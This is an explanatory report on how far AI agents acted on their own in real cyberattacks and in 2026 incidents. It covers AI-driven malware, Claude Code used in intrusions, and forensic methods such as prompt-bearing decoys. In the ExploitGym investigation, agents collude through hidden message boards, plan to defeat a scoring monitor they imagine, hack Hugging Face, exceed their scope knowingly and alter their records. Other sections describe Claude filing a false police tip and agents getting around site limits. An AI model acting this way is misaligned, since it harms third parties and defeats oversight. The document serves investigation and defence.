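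This is a fixed workflow, and the model supplied only the wording of the commands. Nothing in Google's description suggests that the results went back to the model, so it could not adapt if a command failed. The attackers could have written the commands into the program themselves, as malware authors usually do.

PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program, was designed to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. One version requested a complete rewrite every hour. In samples that Google examined, the author had disabled the function that would install the new code, and the program could not yet compromise a device. A program that changes its appearance every hour, whether or not anyone has detected it, is not adapting, although Google describes malware of this type as a step towards "more autonomous and adaptive malware".

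A third program, QUIETVAULT, is harder to classify. It steals login credentials, then prompts AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more. If the installed tool is a coding agent, a fixed program has started a reasoning loop, and that part of the theft is agentic even though the rest isn't. An investigator would have to classify the two parts separately.

### PromptLock

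PromptLock is a borderline case, and security researchers initially misread its origin. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*, the security company ESET found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. In 2025, ESET announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware, which is malware that holds a victim's data hostage for payment. ESET told reporters that the code looked unfinished or like a proof of concept. Researchers at New York University then confirmed that they had written it and uploaded it during their final tests. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* also describes it as a research prototype.

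ESET updated its account to include the program's origin but maintained that the samples were the first known AI-powered ransomware. Its analysts could work out from the code what the program would do, but not who had written it or why.

The design appears in Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*. The program goes through four phases in a fixed order: it surveys the computer, identifies valuable files, attacks them and writes a ransom note. Within a phase, the model writes code, the program runs it, and the model checks the result. If the code failed, the model receives corrective feedback and tries again. Treating each phase as a single task, the model's output on attempt $j$ of phase $k$ is

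$$x_{k,j} = \pi(p_k, d_k, r_{k,1}, \ldots, r_{k,j-1})$$

where $p_k$ is the request the programmers wrote for that phase, $d_k$ is the material from earlier phases, and each $r$ is the result of an earlier attempt. The attempts form a loop in which the model adapts. The phases always run from $k = 1$ to $k = 4$.

Raz and colleagues write that the model can "autonomously plan, adapt, and execute" an attack. "Adapt" fairly describes the repair loop, and the system can also encrypt, steal or destroy files depending on the computer. The claim about planning is much weaker. The model could not have planned the whole campaign, because the researchers divided it into innocent-looking tasks to get the model to comply, and it "never sees the full orchestration". They also assumed that the attacker already had access to the victim's machine, and left out negotiation and payment.

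On CSET's scale PromptLock would still be at the most autonomous level, since no person takes part once it starts.

### Anthropic's two campaigns of 2025

Anthropic published accounts of two campaigns in which attackers used Claude Code to carry out intrusions. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the earlier campaign, in which one criminal stole data from organisations including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, and some demands exceeded $500,000.

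The criminal gave Claude Code a file containing preferred methods, rules for prioritising targets and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic called the file "simply a preferential guide" and said the model made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take and how to word the threats.

The second account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). It describes how a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a summary post with the same title, Anthropic put human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign".

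When Anthropic described the earlier extortion campaign again in November, it wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop directing operations". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model made strategic decisions. Comparing the individual decisions helps explain the difference between the two accounts.

| Decision | Extortion campaign | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The criminal wanted money | The group wanted intelligence |
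| Targets | The model scanned for weak systems under the criminal's priorities | The operators entered the targets |
| How to break in | The model, guided by the criminal's preferred methods | The model, but an operator approved the move to active exploitation |
| What to take | The model, on Anthropic's account | The model recommended and an operator approved |
| What to demand | The model suggested sums and drafted the notes | No ransom |

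The model seems to have contributed to more kinds of decisions in the extortion campaign, but it worked for longer between human interventions in the espionage campaign, so either use could be called "more autonomous". The August report describes some of the model's work during live intrusions as "guidance", which suggests that the criminal was often present and choosing whether to follow it. "Strategic" was probably too strong a word for the model's role.

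The November account is also ambiguous about planning. In one passage, Claude breaks complex attacks into smaller tasks and hands them to other copies of itself. In another, Claude performs specific technical actions while "orchestration logic" keeps track of the attack and moves it from one phase to the next. If that logic was ordinary code, the attackers had planned the sequence of phases, much as the NYU researchers did, and Claude planned the work within each phase.

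Guru and colleagues later added details that strengthen the case for real agency. The model decided what to examine next without waiting for an operator, and changed its approach when it encountered unexpected systems. They also reported that a person directed the final transfer of data to the attackers' machine.

### What a share of work measures

A share of work is the number of steps the model took divided by all the steps in the attack. If $m$ is the number of steps the model took and $h$ is the number of human decisions, the share is

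$$S = \frac{m}{m+h}$$

When an agent takes 995 steps and a person makes five decisions, $S$ is 99.5%, even if the person's decisions were which five organisations the agent should attack.

The figure also depends on what counts as a step. Suppose the agent puts the same 995 commands into 20 scripts and runs each script once. The attack is the same, but the agent now has 20 steps to the person's 5, and its share falls to 80%. An agent that fails often and keeps retrying would raise its share without making more of the important decisions. In the espionage campaign, Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as credentials that did not work. Some of its work was worthless to the attackers but would still count towards a total.

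Measuring autonomy by working time gives yet another result. Anthropic illustrated the campaign with two sequences of work. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The person's share of the time was between 3% and 5%, whether calculated from the low or the high ends of these ranges. Anthropic estimated people's share of the total effort at 10 to 20%.

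One could instead give each human decision a weight $w$ to reflect its importance:

$$S_w = \frac{m}{m+wh}$$

If choosing a target matters as much as 199 of the agent's steps, the agent's share in the first example falls from 99.5% to 50%. There is no obvious way to choose this number. Some decisions also determine whether later steps happen. If the person had refused permission after the agent's hundredth step, the other 895 would not have happened.

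These figures exclude the work of building the system. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told reporters that people built the framework around Claude and that this was the hardest part. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, he estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten, and called it "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

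As Klein's comparison with a team of ten suggests, a small group can attack many more organisations when AI does a high share of the work, which matters a great deal to defenders. But that share is poor evidence of who made the decisions that led to a particular victim's loss.

Counting human decision points is more useful, but the count can overstate human control. A person who spends two minutes approving several hours of work may not be checking it. In this campaign, there is some reason to think the operators did check. Klein said that Claude did not move from finding systems to testing them until a person had reviewed its results, and Claude's fabrications gave the operators a reason to review them carefully. A good finding would list who chose the target, who approved the break-in and who decided what to take, and would use the percentage only to describe how the labour was divided.

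### The complaint about evidence

Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. It wrote that the pace "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". The day after publishing its summary post, Anthropic corrected "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". Even the lower rate is too fast for a person to have typed each request, but software can send several prewritten requests a second, so the pace alone does not establish that a model chose them.

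Outsiders complained that they could not check the account. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, traces that other organisations can look for in their own records, such as the addresses of attacking computers. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, made the same complaint and pointed out that possible victims could not tell whether the campaign had reached them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked how often people had intervened and where the model had made things up. She asked for prompts, code samples and examples of failures.

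In CyberScoop's report, Klein replied that Anthropic had privately shared indicators with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This partly answers Beaumont, since some defenders could use the information. It does not answer Easterly, because a list of addresses can confirm that an attack took place, but only prompts and logs can show whether a person or a model chose the next step. Guru and colleagues add helpful details, but these also come from Anthropic and do not include the transcripts.

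Murray also doubted that attackers could get Claude Code to work as reliably as Anthropic's account implied. Later cases have made that doubt much harder to maintain. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cyber operations from December 2025 to August 2026, and in most of them AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one theft, agents did "nearly all of the work" of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

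The clearest adaptation in that account comes from a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then modified and retested it until nothing detected it. Each change depended on a result, unlike PROMPTFLUX's hourly rewrite. The people involved mainly refined the instructions behind these workflows. Anthropic also describes a Chinese-speaking group whose agents searched for vulnerabilities and collected information while their owners were away. That group's automated work covered organisations around the world, but its members concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims in China, a difference that a single percentage for the whole operation would hide.

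### Spain's first notified breach

On 14 September 2026, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach caused by an AI agent. Its deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, wrote the announcement, *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*.

According to the breached organisation, the attacker used an agent built on a well-known language model. The agent looked for vulnerabilities in generic files and logged in. It then searched the application for further vulnerabilities on its own, found one, and was able to change personal data and see invoices.

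The authority had established only that an organisation had notified it of a breach and described the breach in this way. AEPD warned that its information came from the notification and still needed analysis. It described the agent's role with "habría sido ejecutado" (roughly "is said to have been carried out"), a Spanish verb form for unconfirmed reports. The post's headline drops this caution and states that an agent carried out the attack. The headline of Markovic (2026), *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, does the same, although the article quotes the warning.

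Constantin (2026) notes in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* that the authority named neither the model nor the organisation. The announcement also leaves out how the victim recognised an agent, where the working login came from, and what the attacker had told the agent to do. These gaps matter because the authority distinguishes agents from older uses of AI by their ability to plan intermediate tasks, interpret results and change course. A search followed by a login and another search is compatible with these abilities, but a person with a vulnerability scanner might do the same.

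AEPD added that the use of a particular model does not mean that anyone compromised the model or its provider, or that the provider designed the tool for malicious purposes. It described the agent as an instrument that a third party used to link the phases of an attack. By that description, a person decided the purpose of the attack, even if the agent chose every step after the login.

### What a victim can infer from outside

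A victim usually sees only requests, logins, commands and changed files. In these traces, speed, recovery from errors, and a change of approach when something fails can suggest an agent, but each has other possible explanations.

| Trace | What it makes less likely | What else could leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Several actions a second | A person typing each command | An ordinary script, or several people working at once |
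| Recovery from an error | A simple script | A script with prepared alternatives, or a skilled person |
| A new approach after a setback | A script with one route | A skilled person, or a script with several routes |

Klein told VentureBeat that the activity in the espionage campaign was so unlike human behaviour that "it was like watching a machine pretending to be human". That is evidence that a person wasn't carrying out the activity by hand, but it helps much less in distinguishing an agent from a script, since a script would also behave like a machine.

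The value of a trace depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another. For an agent $A$, a rival explanation $B$ and a trace $E$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

Some invented probabilities show how this works. The last column assumes that, under each explanation, the two traces occur independently.

| Explanation | Fast pace | Recovers from an unforeseen error | Both |
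|---|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Script alone | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Skilled person with scripts | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Fixed workflow with a model that repairs code | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Agent | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

With these numbers, the two traces together favour an agent over a person typing by about 39 to 1 and over a script alone by 14 to 1. They barely favour an agent over a skilled person who runs scripts and steps in when one fails. The delay before each correction could help distinguish these two, because a person needs time to read an unfamiliar error and write a fix. If the corrected command arrives two seconds after the failure, a person probably did not write it.

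Investigators still cannot use quick corrections to tell an agent from a fixed workflow like PromptLock's, whose repair loop would leave the same trace. Comparing attacks on several victims may help. If the attacker went through the same phases in the same order at ten organisations with very different systems, someone probably wrote the order in advance. If the order changed with what the attacker found, it is more likely that an agent or a person was choosing the steps.

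Sysdig, a cloud-security company, has reported several attacks in which it inferred the use of AI. It described a November 2025 intrusion only as "AI-assisted". According to a summary of Brucato's *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, the attackers began with stolen credentials and gained control of a cloud account in eight minutes. That speed is impressive, but good scripts could match it if the attacker knew the type of system in advance.

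In May 2026 Sysdig attributed another intrusion to an AI agent. Alger (2026) quotes Sysdig's account of how the attacker took credentials from one system, used them to find a key in another, and used the key to reach a database. Each step depended on what the previous one had found, so to an outside observer the attacker appeared to be adapting. But a competent human intruder would take the same steps, so they are weaker evidence of autonomy than how the attacker handled surprises.

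In June 2026, an attacker that Sysdig named JadePuffer carried out a ransomware attack. *Agentic Ransomware Registers First Major Hit* reports that Sysdig assessed it as the first documented case of agentic ransomware, in which a language model drove the attack "end-to-end". Sysdig also introduced the label "agentic threat actor" for an operator whose ability to attack comes from an AI agent. But CyberScoop reported that the agent "didn't accomplish every step", so "end-to-end" is best read as a claim that the agent took part from the break-in to the ransom note. The label "actor" also makes it easy to forget that someone set up the agent and stood to collect the ransom.

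Investigators can judge autonomy better if they recover the attacker's own files. CyberInsider reported on a 2026 intrusion, described in Google's threat research, in which written instructions served as playbooks for agents that managed scans and fixed errors as they arose. Such instructions help investigators distinguish what was planned beforehand from what the agents worked out during the attack. Investigators still need to read them carefully, because the attacker may have had a model write them.

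Defenders can also build decoy systems containing text that a language model might treat as an instruction. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the models and scaffolds behind attacks, traces this idea to two research teams that built such decoys in late 2024. A simple script would ignore the text, but a model might follow it, revealing that the attack uses a model. This is a better test than speed because it checks for something that scripts cannot do. However, it shows only that a model read the decoy's response, which could also happen in a fixed workflow that passes results to a model.

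Defenders have to set the trap before the attack, and a well-prepared agent may avoid it. *Say Shibboleth* cites a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified decoys 97% of the time when its prompt described the warning signs, and 19% of the time when it did not. If an attacker avoids the trap, that is therefore weak evidence that no agent was present.

The strongest check would be to match the victim's logs with those of the model's provider. If the provider's log shows a request for a command one second before that command appears in the victim's log, investigators can read what the model had seen and why it wrote the command. However, Anthropic found that many attackers use stolen access keys, so the provider's logs may point to the key's rightful owner. An attacker who runs an open model on private hardware leaves no provider log. Investigating is easier when the attacking agent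 belongs to a company that was testing it, as in the Hugging Face attack, because the company can examine the agent's records.

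## What investigators established about agents that exceeded their tasks

When an AI company's own agents cause harm during a test, outsiders' understanding depends on how much the company shares. Three investigations from 2026 had very different access to evidence. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the July attack on Hugging Face using transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Anthropic reviewed its own models in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) describe 48 hours that their digital forensics company, Asymmetric Security, spent tracing OpenAI's agents through public data.

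| Investigation | Who investigated | What they could examine | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Three outside researchers | About 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, and the agents' messages to each other | The researchers, but OpenAI could redact |
| Anthropic's review | The company itself | Its own records of evaluations and internal use | Anthropic |
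| Asymmetric Security's study | An outside company | Traces left on public websites | Asymmetric Security |

As far as anyone knows, no person asked for the harmful acts in these cases, so investigators could not trace the purpose to a criminal or a spy.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to use one specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Hundreds of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face's real servers.

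Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought, so the report paraphrases many others. The investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

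They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI:

- Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
- What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
- What were the key actions, and in what order?
- What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
- Did copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
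- Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym. The agreement left out three subjects from METR's proposal for such investigations: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. ExploitGym contributed to the attack because some of its target programs, 30–40% by its developers' estimate, cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

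### A plan against a check that did not exist

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them. Others soon replied, and within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task.

The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents spent the next few days trying to defeat the check they imagined, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Activity peaked on 11 July. Many agents stopped running early the next day, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and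 Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

The plan therefore rested on a false belief, like that of the disk-cleaning agent that mistakes photographs for duplicates. But the disk-cleaning agent does not know it is doing harm, whereas the ExploitGym agents were wrong about which obstacle they faced. Correcting that belief would have removed their reason for the attack, but it would not have made the attack any more acceptable.

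### How firm the figures are

| Finding | How the investigators obtained it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | A text search of transcripts for the board's location | Leaves out agents that used only other channels |
| They sent over 70,000 messages and files | Pattern-matching rules applied to 1.2 million saved entries, most of them fragments of files | The rules misfile some entries |
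| About 700 joined the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and flagged attacks or clear preparation for one | No published error rate, and some agents may have taken part only briefly |
| 9 of 30 agents had work traceable to one coordinator | A random sample, traced back through chains of assignments | Small sample |
| Agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope | A model searched 10 to 30 transcripts for statements to that effect | Gives no rate for the whole group |

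The first two figures are the most reliable. To check whether they had missed any agents, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and had a model search for the writer of each. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and the probable agent behind six more. Only one writer was not found, so unknown agents probably wrote no more than about 5% of the messages, though the check could have missed agents that posted very little. The report's categories for 7 to 13 July add up to about 70,300 messages and 5,200 files, which supports the message count. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* refers to thousands of agents collaborating, which is looser than the evidence supports.

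The figure of 700 depends on what counts as joining the attack. The model that read the transcripts was told to include activities clearly instrumental to the attack, such as searching for exposed Hugging Face passwords. A stricter rule would give a lower number. The criteria also made a large difference in another search in the same investigation. On a narrow reading, at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria put the share at around 50%.

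It also matters which group the 700 are compared with. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 20,000, the share that joined was

$$P(\text{joined}) = P(\text{used board}) \times P(\text{joined} \mid \text{used board}) \approx \frac{1{,}200}{20{,}000} \times \frac{700}{1{,}200} \approx 0.035$$

Yet over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in the hours before the attack joined in. Neither number measures how likely an ordinary agent is to attack a stranger, because most of the agents that stayed out had never found the board and so never faced the choice, and most of those on the board had already spent hours or days looking for ways to cheat.

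### Evidence of planning

The agents' division of labour is the best evidence that they planned. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer set out several ways to defeat the imagined check and assigned work on each to other agents, which often delegated parts of it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the newcomer sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, though this estimate compares two different ways of counting assignments.

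Nine of the 30 sampled agents received work from this coordinator, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 17% and 48%. The figure counts agents that received assignments, whether or not they carried them out. The coordinator sent some assignments once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, but it did not lead the attack, and other agents did most of the organising. The figure is therefore evidence of a planned campaign to cheat, but much weaker evidence that one agent planned the attack.

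Individual agents also weighed the future consequences of their actions, which is lookahead in the sense that Wang, Wu and colleagues use. One agent considered a risky experiment on the scoring process shortly before the end of its run. It dropped the idea after estimating that the result would help in fewer than 5% of cases, while the risk of failing its own task might be above 20%.

Others went ahead with experiments that could end their own runs so that the rest of the group would learn something. An agent that only maximised its own score would not do this, but many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing. One described its own utility as "maybe already near zero", so by their own reckoning they had little to lose. Training may also explain some of the cooperation. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents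 in certain cases. If that training carried over, an agent that accepted a stranger's assignment may have been following a habit more than making a decision. The investigators could not pursue this because training was out of scope.

The attack looks more opportunistic than the cheating that led to it. On 11 July, after one agent had found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another had confirmed it, participation among the agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. A model categorized the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other runs, and 44 as exploring opportunistically. The investigators did not have time to check these tags carefully. From their own reading, they report that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would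 help and hoped to find something interesting.

The coordination also had flaws. Agents set up rules that let one veto another's action, but one agent waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied. Others confidently predicted when their systems would next restart and were wrong. Given these lapses, the evidence fits many agents with similar goals better than a single mind, with some agents planning several days ahead and others reacting to whatever appeared on the board.

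### What the agents wrote about limits

The agents' own words are the strongest evidence that they knew the attack went beyond their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", and carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The investigators found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. In the UK AI Security Institute's case, by contrast, Mythos 5 kept writing that its victim was part of the exercise.

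An investigator could therefore say that particular agents planned a harmful act and knew the user had not authorised it, but not that all 700 did. The search covered 10 to 30 transcripts, so an investigator could say at most that agents "often" did this.

A few agents held back. One decided not to take part in what it called malicious activity. Another asked the board for permission to email a real researcher and request access to some data. A different agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the agent that had asked complied. The vetoing agent appears to be the same one that had found working Hugging Face passwords and later opened the way into the company's servers. It could evidently recognise and respect a limit, so the rest of its conduct is harder to explain as a failure to understand that limits existed.

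The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six. None of them alerted anyone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no obvious way to reach anyone and did not look for one.

### Gaps in the evidence

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Agents were already leaving each other messages by 26 June, but the investigators saw only one transcript from that time. They can therefore describe how cooperation grew on a new board but not how agents first began to cooperate.

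Wijk and colleagues also could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. This ruled out replays like those the UK institute ran with Mythos 5. For instance, they could read that an agent joined in because its task was impossible, but they could not give it a solvable task to see whether it still joined.

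Because most transcripts were extremely long, the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made ordinary errors, such as overlooking a large amount of data for an early graph. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy, asked to review the case, thought the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

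Cotra told Axios that the team does not believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm this. Bias is probably a greater worry than deliberate deception. A model sympathetic to the agents would understate their deception, and the investigators suspect that theirs may also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Such exaggeration would make the agents look more like planners than they were.

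In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent made the record differ from what had happened. This weakens the comparison between a model's output and the action that software carried out, which depends on accurate records of both. The examples that investigators found were small, obvious tests, and more careful alterations would be harder to notice, so 7% is a minimum. The main findings still seem to hold, because preparations for these alterations were visible in the transcripts, and a search for agents that planned to falsify their chains of thought found none. The agents wrote openly about deceiving the automated scorer and seldom mentioned deceiving people.

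### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics argue that nobody should call the report independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to only seven questions and could remove material, and METR's access to future incidents depends on the company's goodwill. The critics want neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, and suggest that the law require this for incidents above a certain severity.

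Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. They point out that OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still going on, answered their questions, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice asked them back. They call this a strong precedent.

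The investigators had some leverage because they were allowed to publish their doubts. By the second visit they had about 285 transcripts. They looked in them for the writers of 15 messages about Hugging Face, found only three, and reported this in their draft. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the investigators back to examine a nearly complete set. On this third visit they learned that agents had successfully altered records, which was one of the most important findings.

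The critics are still right about how the investigation was set up. An air-accident board does not need an airline's permission to return, and it does not have to consider whether a harsh report will keep it out of the next investigation. In this case, though, the narrow scope probably weakened the investigation more than the redactions did. The published report is unflattering to OpenAI. But the investigators could not examine the training or run the model, so even with complete editorial freedom they could not have explained why so many agents behaved this way.

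OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. Axios describes it as a technical account of how the agents hacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues focus on the agents' reasoning and cooperation, and rely on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the intrusion. The two reports do not independently confirm each other, because OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its report and commented on the investigators' drafts. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

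OpenAI's public statements cover a longer period. In an earlier talk at Black Hat, a security conference, the company said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that agents continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. The outside investigators did not examine those events, so the public has little evidence beyond the company's account of what happened inside its systems.

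### Anthropic's review of its own models

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. US government agencies ran some of the sites. According to the review, in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, though it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

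This account describes the cases by what the model did when it met an obstacle. That is good evidence that the model adapted, but it does not establish that the model had a plan or knew anyone would object. "Unintended" means that the company did not intend the behavior, so the word can cover both an agent's misunderstanding and a deliberate deception.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam. An agent might do this to mislead the police, or because it thought its task required a completed form and invented the contents. The police would see the same tip either way. To tell which explanation is right, an investigator would need the instructions, the transcript and preferably some reruns with a clear statement that the site was real.

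A company is well placed to investigate incidents involving its own models. Anthropic has its own transcripts and can rerun its own models, whereas the investigators at OpenAI could not rerun the main model in their case. It can also find incidents that outsiders would not recognise as the work of an AI system. Its admissions deserve some weight, since a company gains little by inventing cases in which its models ignored restrictions.

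The reassurances in Anthropic's review deserve less trust. Readers cannot tell from a company's list of cases how many its search missed. Wijk and colleagues could test their coverage by tracing a random sample of messages, but an outsider would need access to Anthropic's records to run a similar test. The company also has an interest in how it describes the harm. Anthropic called the impact minimal, while the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). These judgements concern different things, but the company's review includes only its own.

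Claims about a model's beliefs need particular caution. To its credit, Anthropic withdrew its July claim that its models had apparently believed they were in a simulation, but for two months the public had no independent account to compare with that claim.

### Following agents through public traces

Majid and colleagues worked from archived web requests, public reports by website-scanning services and messages that agents had left on open sites. They did not have the agents' prompts or chains of thought. The activity took place between March and September 2026 and involved the websites of the Australian government and many other organisations.

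The investigators infer that the agents' original task was to research public health and other statistics, possibly as part of an evaluation. When the agents had trouble getting the data, they used outside web services to get around the limits of their test environment. They also looked for files that organisations had exposed by accident and tried to create accounts. They reached several staging environments, where developers test a website before release. Some returned data, all of it public as far as the investigators know.

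Public traces often record an attempt without its outcome. The team found requests for private files on a climate-data website but no evidence that any succeeded. They also examined an attempt to make a US Department of Education database return more records than it should, but did not verify that it worked. Summaries can easily blur the difference between an attempt and a success. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports from the company's initial findings that the agents accessed data from 55 websites, while the fuller account uses the word "probing" when it names some of the same organisations.

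The team could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data. Some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible, so a lack of evidence tells investigators little. Suppose that only one in five cases of access to sensitive data would leave a public trace that survives. Finding no trace would then multiply the odds that such access occurred by

$$\frac{P(\text{no trace} \mid \text{access})}{P(\text{no trace} \mid \text{no access})} = \frac{0.8}{1} = 0.8$$

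which barely changes them. With complete server logs, in which nearly every access would appear, the same negative result would be close to decisive.

Public data still gives some evidence of how agents choose their steps. Their switch to outside services after a difficulty suggests adaptation, and some agents left messages saying what they wanted. On one public wiki, an agent asked others for exact prescription figures and for technical details that would help retrieve them. Fortune (2026) reported that other researchers had found close to 30 edits that agents made between May and July on a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, with links to help each other. On simple text-sharing sites, researchers found more than 100 messages in which agents coordinated on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa.

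These finds are valuable because OpenAI did not select them. They support what its researchers told Wijk and colleagues, that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, and they show agents cooperating on work unrelated to ExploitGym. The outsiders who made these finds covered the longest period, but they had the least access and could not see what the agents had been told. If a task allowed an agent to use any public website, some of this conduct would look much less like a breach of its limits.

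The Australian case is hard to assess because a record of this sort is missing. According to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*, Anthony Albanese said in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked a health department website in June and accessed public and non-public data. He said that it had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that code in archived copies of the site directed visitors to an address that required no login. The agent may simply have followed that code.

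Both accounts could be partly true. The site might have refused several of the agent's requests before the agent followed a route that the site left open, in which case it adapted without breaking through anything. OpenAI said only that its models "took actions we did not intend". The agent's activity logs would show which requests the site refused and what the agent tried next, but neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released them when Martin wrote on 25 September.

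## How autonomy affects legal and moral responsibility

Nobody can sue OpenAI's agent, whether it broke into the Australian health site or went to an address that required no login. An AI system owns nothing and is not a legal person, so courts have to find a person or company to hold responsible. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few American precedents settle who pays for the acts of rogue agents, and that the question is harder because both the developer and the user shape what a model does.

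### Purpose, foresight, control and profit

Responsibility for a machine's act usually depends on who set its purpose, who could foresee the harm, who could have stopped it and who profited. With ordinary software, one person or company often fits several of these descriptions, but when a system runs in a reasoning loop, different people tend to fit each one.

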